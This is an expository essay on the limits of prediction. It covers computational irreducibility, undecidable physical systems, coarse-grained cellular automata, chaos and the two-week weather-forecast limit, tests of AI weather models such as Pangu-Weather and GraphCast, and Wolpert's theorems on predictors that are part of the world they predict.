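Wolfram's claims about irreducibility go well beyond what anyone has proved. He sorted automata by eye into four classes: those that settle down, those that repeat or form nested patterns, those that look random, and those with localised structures that move and interact. From computer experiments, he hypothesised that most automata in the last two classes are irreducible. He argued that irreducible systems are common in nature and that this is why physicists have trouble with complex systems. He also conjectured that the limits usually blamed on chaos and quantum measurement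 only reflect an incomplete analysis of the systems involved.

The firmest result about the elementary rules is that rule 110 is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. Whether this makes it irreducible depends on the definition. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) proposed a strict one in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, under which a process is irreducible if nobody can compute its nth state without following roughly the same path as a simulation. They proved that no method of computing the nth state of such a process can be faster than the simulation. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) uses a formal definition based on the same idea and says that nobody has yet rigorously shown that rule 110 meets it.

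Even if a system is irreducible, a forecaster may be able to predict it by running the same steps on a faster computer and finishing before the system does. This works for rule 30, where updating each cell takes one simple operation, but not for the air in an office if the forecaster tracks every molecule.

### The halting problem

Some questions cannot be answered even by running every step on a faster computer. The standard example uses the Turing machine, which Alan Turing defined in 1936. It has a head that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing 0s and 1s according to a finite table of rules. A Turing machine can carry out any algorithm that an ordinary computer can.

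Some programs eventually stop and others run forever. The halting problem asks for one algorithm that can take any program and any input and say correctly which will happen. The proof that no such algorithm exists, usually credited to Turing, is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that such an algorithm exists, and call it H.
2. Use H to write a new program D. When D receives the text of a program P, it asks H whether P would halt if given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, D runs forever. If the answer is no, D halts.
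3. Run D on its own text. If D halts, then H must have answered that it would not. If D runs forever, then H must have answered that it would halt. Either way H was wrong, so H cannot exist.

A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. Rice's theorem extends undecidability from the question of whether a program halts to nearly every question about what programs compute. The answer for one particular program may still be easy to find. Running a program for long enough will show that it halts, if it does, but there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop.

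### Undecidable physical systems

Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, extended this result to physics by showing that a single particle moving under forces in three dimensions can act as a Turing machine. Even if someone knows exactly where the particle starts, he wrote, "virtually any question about" the long-term dynamics of such systems "is undecidable".

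Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes Moore's system as a kind of pinball machine. The ball's starting position is a number with endless decimal places, whose digits store the contents of a Turing machine's tape. Curved bumpers shift these digits toward or away from the decimal point, depending on which way they curve. The bumpers reproduce the machine's reading, writing and moving, and the ball leaves the box if the computation halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether the ball would escape would therefore solve the halting problem.

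According to *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022), Moore outlined the forces needed for his particle "although not very precisely". *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) gives an explicit construction for a simpler system, in which one ball on a flat table bounces off fixed walls without losing speed. Moore had suggested that two dimensions might be too few.

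On the billiard table, a line represents each internal state of the Turing machine, and a corridor between two lines represents each possible move between states. The point where the ball crosses a line encodes the tape's contents and the head's position. Within a corridor, a wall made of tiny straight facets sends the ball left if the current cell holds a 0 and right if it holds a 1. Slight changes to the angles of the facets write a new symbol. Parabolic walls then stretch or shrink the distances between possible paths by a factor of three, which is equivalent to moving the head by one cell.

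If the computation halts, the ball hits the final wall at a right angle, retraces its path and keeps repeating it. Otherwise, the path never repeats. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every starting point on the table, whether the ball's motion is periodic.

Other researchers have used the same strategy for materials and fluids. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf designed an imaginary quantum material in which a given computation determines whether there is a spectral gap, a minimum energy needed to lift the material out of its lowest energy state. The material has a gap if the computation halts and none if it runs forever. In 2021 Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto described another material, for which no algorithm can always determine whether energy will spread evenly through it. The same year, Miranda and colleagues described an idealised fluid in which no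 algorithm can always determine whether a floating object will ever reach a certain region. By 2026 she and others had also found steady flows that act as Turing machines under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe ordinary viscous fluids.

All of these results concern what happens eventually. Miranda and Ramos can calculate how long the ball takes to carry out each step of the computation, so anyone with enough computing power can work out where it will be after a million steps. Only questions without a time limit, such as whether the ball will ever return, are undecidable. Forecasters mostly answer questions with deadlines, such as whether a government will fall by December, and the proofs do not show that any such question is unanswerable.

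### Typical cases and finite precision

An undecidability proof can rest on unusual cases that may be rare in practice. Quanta Magazine notes that physicists may still be able to calculate the spectral gap of copper, even though no method works for every imaginable material. The proof relies on a material that, unlike copper, was designed to imitate a computer.

*Undecidability in Rn* (Parker, 2003) found that some questions about physical systems are undecidable even if an algorithm may fail on some starting states, as long as a state picked at random has zero probability of being one of them. Parker later applied a similar test to planetary systems, where the known stable orbits form a set full of gaps, and concluded that their stability is probably undecidable in this sense too. But the 2003 paper also found that sets like this can often be approximated, so an algorithm may be able to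 answer correctly in all but an arbitrarily small share of cases. For probability forecasts, that is nearly as good as having the answer.

*On the algorithmic descriptive complexity of attractors in topological dynamics* (2023) cites a more troubling case for probability forecasters. In 2020, Cristobal Rojas and Michael Yampolsky described a simple system whose typical long-run statistics are not computable. Even a forecaster who wanted to know only how often the system visits each state, rather than its exact path, could not rely on an algorithm. This result again concerns an idealised system left to run forever.

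The constructions also need more precision than a physical table could have. The facets on Miranda and Ramos's table get smaller as the head moves away from its starting cell. If the lines across the table were a metre long, the facets for reading the cell seven places to the right would be about 10⁻¹¹ metres wide, a tenth of the width of an atom, and the slightest vibration would make the ball miss them. Miranda and Ramos argue that their result still points to limits in ordinary mechanics, because steep but smooth forces can approximate hard walls. But the approximation they cite holds over finite times, and the undecidable questions are about motion that goes on forever.

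Physicists disagree about how much this matters. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the results are profound but "ultimately have no implications for humans". Every object in a laboratory has finitely many parts and every measurement has finitely many digits, so in principle one could list all the system's possible configurations and see what follows from each. Moore considers this objection "sort of solipsistic". Scientists routinely treat finite things as infinite. For example, they model the ocean as a continuous fluid because they could not analyse it molecule by molecule.

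Wolpert is right about undecidability in the strict sense, since a finite deterministic system must eventually repeat a state, and a forecaster who waits for the repetition will know everything the system can ever do. But the wait may be impossibly long, because even a computer with 309 bits of memory has more than 10⁹³ configurations and could pass through most of them before repeating one. Whether such a machine will ever stop can therefore be determined in principle, but if there is no shortcut, doing so may take too many steps to be feasible.

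### Coarse-graining irreducible automata

Wolfram's account of irreducibility assumes that the forecaster wants the exact state of every cell. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested what happens if she wants only a coarse-grained picture, in which each cell stands for a block of several original ones.

Israeli and Goldenfeld first chose a block size N and worked out how a block changes over N steps, given the blocks on either side of it. They then chose a projection, which assigns a coarse colour to each possible block and gives the same colour to blocks that differ only in details it ignores. They required the coarse colours of three neighbouring blocks to determine the middle block's next coarse colour exactly, whatever the ignored details were. If a projection meets this requirement, a forecaster can coarse-grain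 the starting row once and then run only the coarse automaton, which takes fewer steps and has fewer cells.

They searched for projections in two ways. For blocks of up to four cells, they tried every way of reducing the blocks to two colours, which for four cells means 65,534 projections. They also looked for projections that merge as few blocks as possible, which let them use larger blocks but often left many colours.

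Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including members of all four of Wolfram's classes. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with the versions of each that swap left and right, black and white, or both. They did not know whether these rules resist coarse-graining, but in the full paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspect that the search just needed more computing power.

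Israeli and Goldenfeld had one of their clearest successes with rule 146, whose patterns look random and which may be irreducible. They grouped its cells into threes and coloured a coarse cell black only if all three were black. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so every black region next to white shrinks at a steady rate. A forecaster can therefore predict how long a large black region will last without knowing the random-looking detail around it.

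The result is weaker than the count of 240 makes it look, because a coarse-grained rule can be as complicated as the original. Using blocks of six cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced rule 110's 64 possible blocks to 63 coarse colours, which barely simplifies it. They also reduced rule 110 to rule 0, under which every cell turns white after one step. To do this, they coloured a block of five cells black only if it read 01010, a pattern that rule 110 can never produce, so the only prediction from the coarse automaton is that this pattern won't appear after the start. *Prediction* therefore overstates the result when it describes rule 110 as relatively simple and predictable at a coarse enough scale.

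Rule 110 was the only elementary rule Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be undecidable, so they looked elsewhere for a less trivial example. They used a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Albert and Culik had left part of the rule table unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld had cells keep their colour in those cases. Grouping the cells in pairs then gave a four-colour automaton in which nothing ever changes. It correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure but leaves out the more complicated behaviour around them.

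A coarse description is more useful when it keeps the information the forecaster needs. Rule 184 is a simple model of a one-lane road, where a black cell is a car that moves forward whenever the space ahead is empty. Grouping its cells in pairs and counting the cars in each pair gives a three-colour automaton that shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams. It doesn't show which cell of a pair a car is in, but a traffic forecaster wouldn't usually need to know that.

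Israeli and Goldenfeld also conjectured that nearly every cellular automaton has some coarse-grained description if the blocks are large enough. They reasoned that the rule for large blocks is highly structured, since a short program can generate it from the original rule however large the blocks are. Their numerical tests, with 10,000 randomly chosen automata for most settings, supported the conjecture, but they had no proof. In one test they looked only for patterns that can never appear, which leads to the same trivial prediction as in rule 110. In a second test they excluded coarse-grained descriptions of that kind, and the chance of finding one of another kind still rose as the rules became more structured.

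Weather models also coarse-grain, tracking averages over large volumes of air instead of individual molecules. But in the atmosphere, unlike in Israeli and Goldenfeld's automata, the omitted details can later affect the averages.

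## Chaos and the limit of weather forecasts

A gust too small for any weather model to represent can affect where a thundercloud forms, and the cloud can alter the pressure pattern over a continent some days later. People call this the butterfly effect, but the name covers two claims. The first is that small errors in the starting state grow exponentially, which is chaos. If only this claim is true, better measurements can always extend a forecast, though each extension takes more effort than the last. The second claim is that errors at the smallest scales grow so fast that no improvement in measurement could extend a forecast beyond a fixed number of days.

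### The Lyapunov exponent

Suppose a forecaster knows the exact law of a system but starts from a state that is wrong by a small amount δ₀. After a time t her error is δ(t). In a chaotic system it grows exponentially on average:

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt).

The rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It is the value that (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀) approaches when δ₀ shrinks to zero and t then grows without limit. A system has as many exponents as variables, but the largest soon dominates how the gap between nearby states changes. Nearby states separate if it is positive and converge if it is negative, as pendulums do when friction brings them to rest.

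A forecast stays useful until its error reaches some tolerated size Δ. Setting δ(T) = Δ and solving for T gives

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The forecast horizon T is the time it takes for a forecast's error to grow from its initial size δ₀ to Δ, the typical difference between two states picked at random. If small errors grow exponentially at rate λ, making δ₀ ten times smaller adds (ln 10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to T, however long T was before. Errors in today's weather forecasts double in about a day, so λ is about 0.69 per day. Measurements ten times more accurate would therefore add about 3.3 days, and another tenfold improvement would add another 3.3. Adding 30 days would require measurements about a billion (2³⁰) times more accurate.

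Because λ is an average, an individual forecast can stay accurate for more or less time than the formula gives. In the fish pond example, the Freshman's rule 4r(1 − r) multiplies a small error in r by |4 − 8r| each week. This factor is close to 4 when the pond is nearly empty or nearly full and close to 0 when it is half full. Over many weeks it averages to a doubling, so λ is ln 2 per week. Someone who starts with an error of 0.001 and can tolerate 0.1 has about 6.6 weeks, though some starting points would give her longer. The formula stops working once the error is large, because no error can exceed the size of the pond.

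### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, a research group, uses a simplified game of pinball as an example. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The ball crosses a flat, frictionless board and bounces off the disks without losing speed.

1. The ball's path misses the centre of the first disk by some distance b. It strikes the disk at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ.
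2. A second ball on a parallel path, displaced by a tiny distance db, strikes at an angle that differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ).
3. Each ball leaves at the same angle to the surface as it arrived, which doubles the difference, so their paths now diverge by 2dθ.
4. The balls travel at least L before the next disk. By then they are at least 2L dθ apart, which equals 2L db/(R cos θ). Since cos θ is at most 1, this is at least (2L/R) db, or 5 db.

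The error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it is at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the middle of a disk that the other misses completely.

Here λ is ln 5, or 1.6 per bounce, so a tenfold improvement in aim adds only 1.4 predictable bounces. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre gives about three predictable bounces. Making it a million times more accurate, to within the width of an atom, raises the number to 12.

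By the horizon formula, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would allow about 22 bounces of the pinball to be predicted. AI Impacts puts the limit for any intelligence at 12, because it wrongly assumes that the principle prevents anyone from locating the ball more precisely than an atom's width. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the best compromise between uncertainty in position and uncertainty in direction is about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. An atom's width is still a sensible practical limit, since the ball and the disks are made of vibrating atoms. The choice of limit matters little, because even ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

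### Lorenz's two models

In 1963 Edward Lorenz published a model of convection with three variables. Two runs of it from nearly identical states separate exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on how small the initial difference is, so the horizon formula applies. T grows without limit as δ₀ approaches zero. Long forecasts of a system with this kind of chaos therefore require a very small initial error, but there is no fixed limit on how far ahead they can reach.

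Lorenz's 1969 model has motions of many sizes, as the atmosphere does. Small eddies turn over faster than large ones, so an error in the smallest eddies ruins the forecast of them very quickly. It then spreads to eddies twice as large, then to the next size up, and so on. Let τ be the time the error takes to make the last of these steps, to the largest eddies. In the kind of turbulence that produces a finite limit, each halving of eddy size shortens the step by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. An error that starts in infinitely small eddies then reaches the largest ones after

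τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 2.7τ.

Better instruments confine the initial error to smaller eddies, which adds terms to the end of this series. Each new term is smaller than the one before, and the total cannot exceed 2.7τ even with infinitely many terms.

Whether the series has a finite sum depends on how the wind's energy is divided among motions of different sizes. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes observations in which energy falls steeply as motions get smaller, in proportion to k⁻³, down to about 400 km, and more gently, as k⁻⁵ᐟ³, below that size. Here k is the number of waves that fit into a given distance. The fixed limit comes from the motions smaller than 400 km. Under the steeper law, every step takes equally long, so the series has no finite sum and the horizon can be extended as in the 1963 model.

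In the real atmosphere, the errors spread in three stages. Tiny errors first grow in rain clouds, where rising air releases heat, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in two forecasts no longer resemble each other. Waves and outflow from the cloud tops then carry the differences outward. Finally, the differences grow within the large pressure systems until the weather is no longer predictable.

Selz and Craig tested this with ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of air motion on a grid. They ran it in groups of five from almost identical starting states and measured how far the winds diverged within each group. When the initial differences were a thousandth of the uncertainty in current measurements, the variance of the winds grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours in the finest version of the model, which has a 2.5 km grid. The typical difference in wind therefore grew about 300-fold,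 whereas errors of the usual size take a day to double.

They then used coarser versions of ICON to measure how long a forecast lasted with ten different sizes of starting error. Cutting the error to a tenth of its current size lengthened the forecast as the Lyapunov formula predicts. Further cuts helped less and less, and the forecast length levelled off at about 12 to 13 days. Today's errors are therefore still large enough that the simpler kind of chaos dominates on average. The fixed limit starts to matter only when measurements become about ten times more accurate.

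### The origin of the two-week figure

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the two-week limit, which is often credited to Lorenz, to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere and extrapolated to a limit of about two weeks. Lorenz's 1969 model gave a similar limit by a different method, but it left out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive large storms, a criticism Lorenz later acknowledged.

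Later estimates come from models that include these processes. In simulations with grids fine enough to represent individual storms, errors stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Selz and Craig's estimate of 12 to 13 days from ICON depends on their cutoff, which was when the variance between runs reached a quarter of its final level. A user who could tolerate larger errors would get a longer horizon from the same simulations.

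The two-week figure applies to large-scale pressure patterns. Forecasters usually track these by the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its sea-level value (Kieu 2024, *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*). Rainfall from individual storm systems is predictable for only a day or two, and the intensity of a tropical cyclone for one to three days after its peak.

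Theory gives reason to expect a finite limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted, and simulations put that limit at about two weeks. No one has proved the two-week figure, though, and the simulations contain approximations.

### Statistics that outlast the forecast

A chaotic system's long-run statistics can be predictable even when its state is not. Two ponds that follow the Freshman's rule and start with almost equal numbers of fish will have unrelated populations within a few months. Yet from almost any starting point, the population is below a tenth of the maximum in about 20% of weeks and above nine-tenths in another 20%. The rule determines how common these weeks are, so the starting population affects only when they come. Many chaotic systems have predictable statistics like these, but Rojas and Yampolsky's example with uncomputable statistics shows that not every system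 does.

The atmosphere's long-run statistics depend mainly on sunlight, the composition of the air and the state of the oceans. These change slowly or on a known schedule, so a forecaster can predict the seasons without knowing the weather on any particular day. The statistics will shift if the composition of the air changes, and past records alone may not show how.

Slow processes also make some forecasts possible weeks or months ahead, but observations cover only a few decades, which is too short to learn these processes well. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes training a model on more than 10,000 years of artificial climate generated by an existing AI weather model. The new model makes a long-range forecast in a single step. After adjustment to real conditions, it was about as skilful as the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) system for forecasts weeks to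 months ahead.

Learned simulators do not always get the statistics right over long runs. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine of them for a simulated year. The runs that failed blew up, drifted away from a realistic climate, or lost the seasonal cycle. Models that stayed stable tended to remove noise from their inputs, while unstable ones amplified small, fast fluctuations.

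### Learned simulators and tiny errors

A model that removes small disturbances may also lack the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig (2023) first tested this on Pangu-Weather, Huawei's learned simulator, in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* When the starting states differed by as much as today's measurement errors, Pangu-Weather's forecasts diverged roughly as ICON's did. With differences a thousand times smaller, the variance in wind among its forecasts grew only 3.1-fold in three days and was then about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON.

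In a 2026 paper, Selz and Craig repeated the test on six AI models with different designs. Some never showed the rapid early growth in errors. Their forecasts stayed accurate for longer as the starting error shrank, as if there were no limit to how far ahead the atmosphere could be predicted. Others did show fast growth, and the forecast range of Google DeepMind's GraphCast levelled off at about 15 days. In ICON the fast growth follows the rain, but in these models it did not, and it seemed to come from rounding errors in the chips. It disappeared in two of the models when they ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips, and GraphCast's apparent limit moved from 15 days to 17.

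Selz and Craig blame the training data. Each state in a reanalysis differs from the true atmosphere by a measurement error a thousand times larger than the disturbances in their test, so the data contain no examples of how a tiny error grows. A model trained on these data to minimise its average error should give nearly the same forecast for two nearly identical starting states.

Newer models produce a range of possible forecasts, not just one. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four of them with ECMWF's conventional system. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread from small scales to large ones, as they should. Chen and colleagues also report that the models do not reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors well, but their evidence comes mostly from one model, NeuralGCM. In the other three, small-scale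 differences started at their maximum size, so there was no early growth to observe. This study and the one on six models both used a single starting date, 26 June 2021, chosen because of strong storms over North America.

A simulator that leaves out small motions would make the atmosphere look predictable without limit whether or not the real atmosphere had one, so neither result shows that the atmosphere is more predictable than meteorologists thought. Leaving out small motions does not seem to harm ordinary forecasts, because the errors in today's measurements are far larger than a butterfly's disturbance.

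### Predicting the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that learned simulators forecast so well in large part because they leave out small motions. Part of their evidence comes from two networks trained on the same data, one to predict tomorrow's weather from today's and the other to predict yesterday's, which they called a backcast. They scored both by anomaly correlation, which measures how well the predicted departures from normal weather match the real ones. A value of 1 is perfect, and meteorologists usually consider a forecast useful while the value is above 0.6. By this standard, forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height were useful for 9.1 days and backcasts for 6.5.

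In theory, the backcasts should not have worked. Friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, just as a hot spot in a metal bar fades into its surroundings. When the equations are run backwards, they magnify every slight unevenness, and the smallest features grow fastest. When Hassanzadeh's group ran physical equations backwards on a computer, the results soon blew up. Successful backcasts also appear to violate the second law of thermodynamics, which gives time its direction.

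Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the cause in Lorenz 96, a simplified system with 8 slow variables, representing large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones, representing small-scale processes. They trained 12 networks of the same design. Some were given only the slow variables at widely spaced times, which is roughly the kind of data weather models receive about the atmosphere. These networks forecast the slow variables well, could also backcast them, and showed no butterfly effect. Networks given every variable at every time step behaved much more like the true system, in that their backcasts became unstable and tiny errors grew quickly, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

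The proposed common cause is coarse-graining. When the data leave out small, fast motions, a network can still learn their average effect on the large ones. Because it doesn't have to calculate the small motions themselves, it avoids the errors that would spread from them to the large ones. In the coarsest version of Lorenz 96, the learned Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables was about one-eighth of the true one. The learned system is also closer to reversible, which is why backcasting works for a while. It is not fully reversible, so the past remains harder to predict than the future.

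They then looked for the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Run on their own, the 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0 days. But tiny errors grew in the 1-hour network much as they do in ICON.

Accumulated error probably explains much of the drop from 9.3 days to 2.0, so the drop is weaker evidence for coarse-graining than it looks. A nine-day forecast takes 9 steps with the 24-hour network and 216 with the 1-hour network, and every step adds some error even if no small motions are involved. Pangu-Weather's designers meant the short-step networks only to fill in the hours between the longer steps. Kieu found that a much simpler network also predicted a distant day better in one jump than in a chain of hourly steps. In Lorenz 96, shortening the time step had little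 effect on a network's general behaviour if the fast variables were still missing, and Pangu-Weather's training data likewise lack most small-scale motions at any time step. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the 1-hour network has the real butterfly effect, partly because its errors do not always grow fastest where it rains.

The Lorenz 96 experiments support the paper's explanation better, because the networks shared one design and differed only in their data. The explanation still applies only to forecasts of large-scale weather. Coarse-graining may also be one reason AI models have trouble with unprecedented extremes, a possibility the paper leaves open.

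### The estimate of 10³⁰ years

These results also help explain why an old argument against learning to forecast from data was wrong. In 1969 Lorenz studied forecasting by analogues, which means finding a past day whose weather closely resembled today's and predicting whatever happened next. He concluded that close matches across a whole hemisphere were too rare for this to work. The estimate of 10³⁰ years also assumed this method, according to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, but Pangu-Weather learned to forecast from 39 years of data.

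Such estimates are enormous because each additional feature that must agree makes a match rarer. If a good match requires 30 independent features to agree to within a tenth of their range, only about one past state in 10³⁰ will match.

Neural networks can forecast the weather without finding a past match for the whole atmosphere. They fit a smooth rule to all the data at once, so they can interpolate between observed states to ones that no one has observed. They can also learn about a storm in one region from similar storms elsewhere, so 40 years of global weather data are far more useful than 40 years of hemispheric matches. The networks work with coarse-grained data, too, in which errors grow more slowly.

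### Starting conditions fitted in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit using a version of GraphCast with a grid spacing of one degree. They started a forecast from a reanalysis and compared it with the weather that followed. They then calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted the numbers to reduce it, and repeated the process hundreds of times. They fitted 14 days of weather for each of 732 starting times in 2020, and extended the fit to 32 days for 61 of them.

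The fitted starting states reduced the squared error of forecasts ten days ahead by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In the 32-day group, forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height stayed above an anomaly correlation of 0.6 for 27.5 days and kept statistically significant skill for 33 days.

The method used the weather of the following weeks to choose the starting state, so these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. Someone who films a pinball through 12 bounces can work out where it started to within the width of an atom, because each bounce magnifies differences in position fivefold. She could not have known the position that precisely before the launch. Similarly, many starting states fit a given morning's observations about equally well, and only the later weather shows which one leads to a good forecast.

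The precision required also suggests that nobody could have measured these starting states. Small errors in GraphCast double in about a day, so by the horizon formula, a 30-day forecast needs a starting state about a billion times more accurate than the final forecast. Vonich and Hakim had to switch from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers for the longer fits because the adjustments had become too fine for 32-bit precision.

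Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they cannot find such starting states in advance, and claim only that the states exist. Their existence is still interesting because GraphCast leaves out small-scale motions entirely. If those motions scramble the large-scale weather within two weeks, no starting state should let such a coarse model follow the real atmosphere for a month. Vonich and Hakim therefore suggest that small errors may affect the large scales only weakly.

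The fitting may instead have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. To check this, the researchers ran Pangu-Weather from the fitted states. Four days ahead, the error fell by 21% on average, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Part of this difference arises because GraphCast takes in two successive states of the atmosphere and Pangu-Weather only one, and because Pangu-Weather lacks some of the adjusted variables. But a real correction to the state of the atmosphere should help any good model, so much of the gain was probably specific to GraphCast.

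Some of the adjustments look like real corrections. On average, the adjustments strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other evidence suggests that the reanalysis makes this circulation too weak. But adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from adjustments tailored to a particular day, which depend on hindsight.

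Vonich and Hakim reported a more direct test in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026). This time they also tried keeping the starting state fixed and adjusting GraphCast itself, with a separate small correction to its internal weights for each of 36 starting dates. Over ten days, adjusting only the starting state reduced the error by 79%, adjusting only the model reduced it by 76%, and adjusting both reduced it by 80%. Because adjusting the model alone reduced the error almost as much, the improvement from adjusting the starting state does not show that the original starting state was wrong.

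They then added Pangu-Weather as a check, accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. With this restriction, the error in the 500-hectopascal height fell by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather, compared with 79% and 14% without it. The restricted changes are more likely to be real corrections, but Pangu-Weather's improvement is no longer independent evidence, because the method selected changes that helped it.

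The results made Vonich and Hakim less confident that their 30-day fits show a longer limit for the atmosphere. They say they cannot yet tell where meaningful shadowing (following the real weather closely) ends and overfitting (adapting to the details of one particular outcome) begins.

### Whether the limit has moved

On present evidence, forecasts have not broken the two-week limit. No one has shown that a forecast made without knowledge of the outcome can predict the weather of a particular day a month ahead. By the usual standard, the best forecasts that Hassanzadeh's group measured were useful for a little over nine days, short of the supposed limit. Forecasts for several weeks ahead can have some skill, but it comes from averaging many runs or from slow processes such as changes in the ocean, which the two-week figure was never meant to cover.

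The fitted starting states do weaken the case for treating two weeks as a fundamental limit. If small-scale errors affect large-scale weather less than they do in ICON, the true limit could be longer. Experiments with learned simulators cannot settle this because the simulators leave out the small scales. A convincing test would be to choose starting states using only the observations available when the forecast is made, and check whether the forecasts still had skill after three or four weeks.

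Forecasts can still improve within this limit. One estimate from conventional models is that making errors in the starting conditions ten times smaller than today's would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

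## Predictors that are part of what they predict

Laplace's demon seems to look at the universe from outside, but every real forecaster is part of the world it predicts. That rarely matters for the weather, because a forecast of rain doesn't affect the rain. It matters more for a bank, because customers who read a forecast that the bank is likely to fail may withdraw their money. Being part of the world also leads to a logical limit that would apply even to a forecaster with perfect data and unlimited computing power.

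### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) looks for limits that hold whatever the laws of physics are. He treats anything that predicts, observes or remembers as an inference device with two parts, a setup and a conclusion. The setup is everything its users feed into it, including the data, the program and the question. The conclusion is a single yes or no. Because the device is part of the universe, its setup X(u) and conclusion Y(u) both depend on u, one complete possible history of the universe.

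Let Γ(u) be something a user wants to know, such as tomorrow's temperature in London. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "is Γ equal to γ?" The answer must be correct in every history in which the device has that setup.

No device can infer everything. For example, a device that must answer "yes" or "no" cannot correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" If it answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer was not "no". If it answers "no", it is wrong because its answer was "no", so the correct answer was "yes". The argument resembles the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, but it does not depend on how the device reaches its answer, so it also applies to machines more powerful than any Turing machine.

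Wolpert shows how to turn the question of whether a computer will answer no into one about the distant future. Suppose the universe is deterministic and a computer gives its answer at noon today. Under the laws of physics, each possible state of the universe at noon in which that answer is yes leads to a particular state a hundred years later. The computer is asked whether the universe will be outside this set of later states a century from now. It will be outside exactly when the computer answers no, so either answer is wrong. Neither more time to calculate nor typing the correct answer into the program beforehand would help.

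Wolpert's second result is that, of two independent devices, at most one can infer the other. Devices are independent if any setup of one is possible alongside any setup of the other. Suppose two trading firms, Alpha and Beta, have independent computers that each answer one yes-or-no question a day. If Alpha's computer can infer Beta's answer, it has a setup for the question "will Beta's answer be yes?", which makes the two answers the same. If Beta's computer can infer Alpha's answer, it has a setup for "will Alpha's answer be no?", which makes the two answers different. Because the computers are independent, both setups could occur on the same day, and the answers would then have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

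These theorems show that no predictor inside a universe can infallibly predict everything about that universe. They do not make any particular quantity unpredictable, so they would not explain poor forecasts of inflation, for example. Wolpert proved that for every single quantity, some device infers it, although a device in his sense is just a pair of mathematical functions and may be impossible to build.

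Two devices can also predict each other imperfectly. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than guessing. If each device has two equally likely setups, chosen independently, the product of their accuracies cannot exceed 1/4. Both can reach 1/2 by answering one question about the other device perfectly and guessing at the opposite question. Each device is then right 75% of the time, averaged over the two questions.

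### Popper and MacKay on self-prediction

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper had already argued that a calculating machine cannot completely predict its own future, even under classical physics. The machine would need a full description of its present state, but storing the description changes the state, so the description is always out of date. The argument doesn't rule out partial self-prediction, such as a laptop estimating how long its battery will last.

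Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, published a related argument in 1960. Suppose a scientist predicts from the state of a woman's brain that she will order tea. The prediction may be right as long as she doesn't hear it. If she hears and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state the scientist analysed, and she may order coffee.

Wolpert considers earlier arguments of this kind too informal. He also rejects the claim that a prediction can't allow for the effect of someone learning it, since engineers who design adaptive control systems routinely make such allowances. MacKay's scientist could look for a prediction that would remain true after the woman believed it.

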